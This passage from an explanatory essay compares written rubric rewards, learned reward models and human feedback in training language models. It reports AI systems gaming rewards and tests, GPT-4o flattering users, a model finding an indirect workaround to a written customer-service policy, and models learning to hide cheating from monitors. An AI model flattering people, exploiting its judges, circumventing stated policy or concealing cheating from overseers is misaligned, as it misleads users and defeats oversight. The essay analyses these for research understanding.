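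This reward is a weighted sum like the engineer's, except that a language model scores each criterion. Anyone can read the criteria and argue about the weights, which isn't possible with a neural reward model. But the criteria can still omit something important. An answer that meets all of them could also recommend scrubbing the kettle while it is plugged in, and lose no points. To reproduce the reward, another team would need the same judge model as well as the same list, because two models may score a vague warning differently.

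The RDA system of Lee, Subramanian and colleagues applies a similar idea to simulated robots. In the BIRD study, the model judge was least accurate on the best agents. The same weakness would be a problem for rubrics, because further training depends on telling the best answers apart.

Guo and colleagues used written criteria less directly. They collected answers to 106,000 prompts, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under a set of guidelines, and trained a reward model to predict the labels. Each answer was judged against the guidelines rather than compared with another answer. They rate DeepSeek-R1's overall safety as moderate, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. That rating reflects all of the model's training, so it doesn't measure what the guidelines contributed.

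The wording of a rule can change how a model behaves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic on a test in which the model had to help a customer under a written policy. The policy ruled out a modification, and the model found an indirect way to make it. The model stopped doing this when Anthropic stated that the policy was meant to prevent every route to a modification. The benchmark had scored the workaround as a failure, while Anthropic praised it as creative problem solving. The policy was an instruction and not a reward, so the case doesn't test rubrics as a training method. But anyone writing a rubric must also decide beforehand whether a clever workaround earns or loses points.

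### Whether human feedback is just another reward function

Critics of human feedback argue that it doesn't solve the problem of specifying a goal, because the agent still maximises a reward function, including its errors. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues covers both written and learned rewards. METR expects something like reward hacking wherever developers use reinforcement learning, even without a programmed reward, because a model can learn to convince its judge instead of doing what the user wants. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate a model.

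The GPT-4o episode supports this argument. The ratings came from users with real requests, and no engineer had written a formula that rewarded flattery. The model still learned behaviour that scored well but that its developers didn't want. InstructGPT's hedging is a milder example, if Ouyang and colleagues are right about its cause.

Defenders reply that people can change their feedback as faults appear, while a formula stays fixed. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can repeat the last two steps of their method indefinitely, collecting comparisons of the newest model's answers and training on them, though in practice most of their comparisons came from models that had learned only from example answers. The endless rallies in Christiano and colleagues' game of Pong showed why it helps to keep collecting feedback as the model changes.

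In April 2025, however, fresh feedback from the same source might have made the problem worse, because some of the users giving it enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI's immediate response was to add a written instruction and restore the old model. It also said it would change how it collected feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. DeepSeek's team avoided reward models for mathematics and code, partly because of the resources needed to keep retraining them.

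Engineers can update written rewards too, as eight of the driving teams in Knox and colleagues' audit did. METR suggests using a monitor to find cases of cheating and then closing the loophole in the scoring program. So both feedback and written rewards allow corrections, but comparisons also let people correct a fault they can't describe in a formula.

METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor can't catch, and cites OpenAI research in which models learned to hide their cheating better. A penalty from a human reviewer would have the same weakness whenever the reviewer could be fooled. Closing the loophole removes the reward for that trick even if no one would have detected it.

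Once an algorithm has turned people's judgements into a score to maximise, human feedback is the same kind of signal as a written reward. Before that point the two differ, because a person can object to something that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's expert testers did when they said that the new GPT-4o felt wrong. Their opinion wasn't part of the reward, so the model had no chance to learn to please them. OpenAI overruled them because the measured results looked good, but it has since said that it will block a release over such objections even when the measured results are good.
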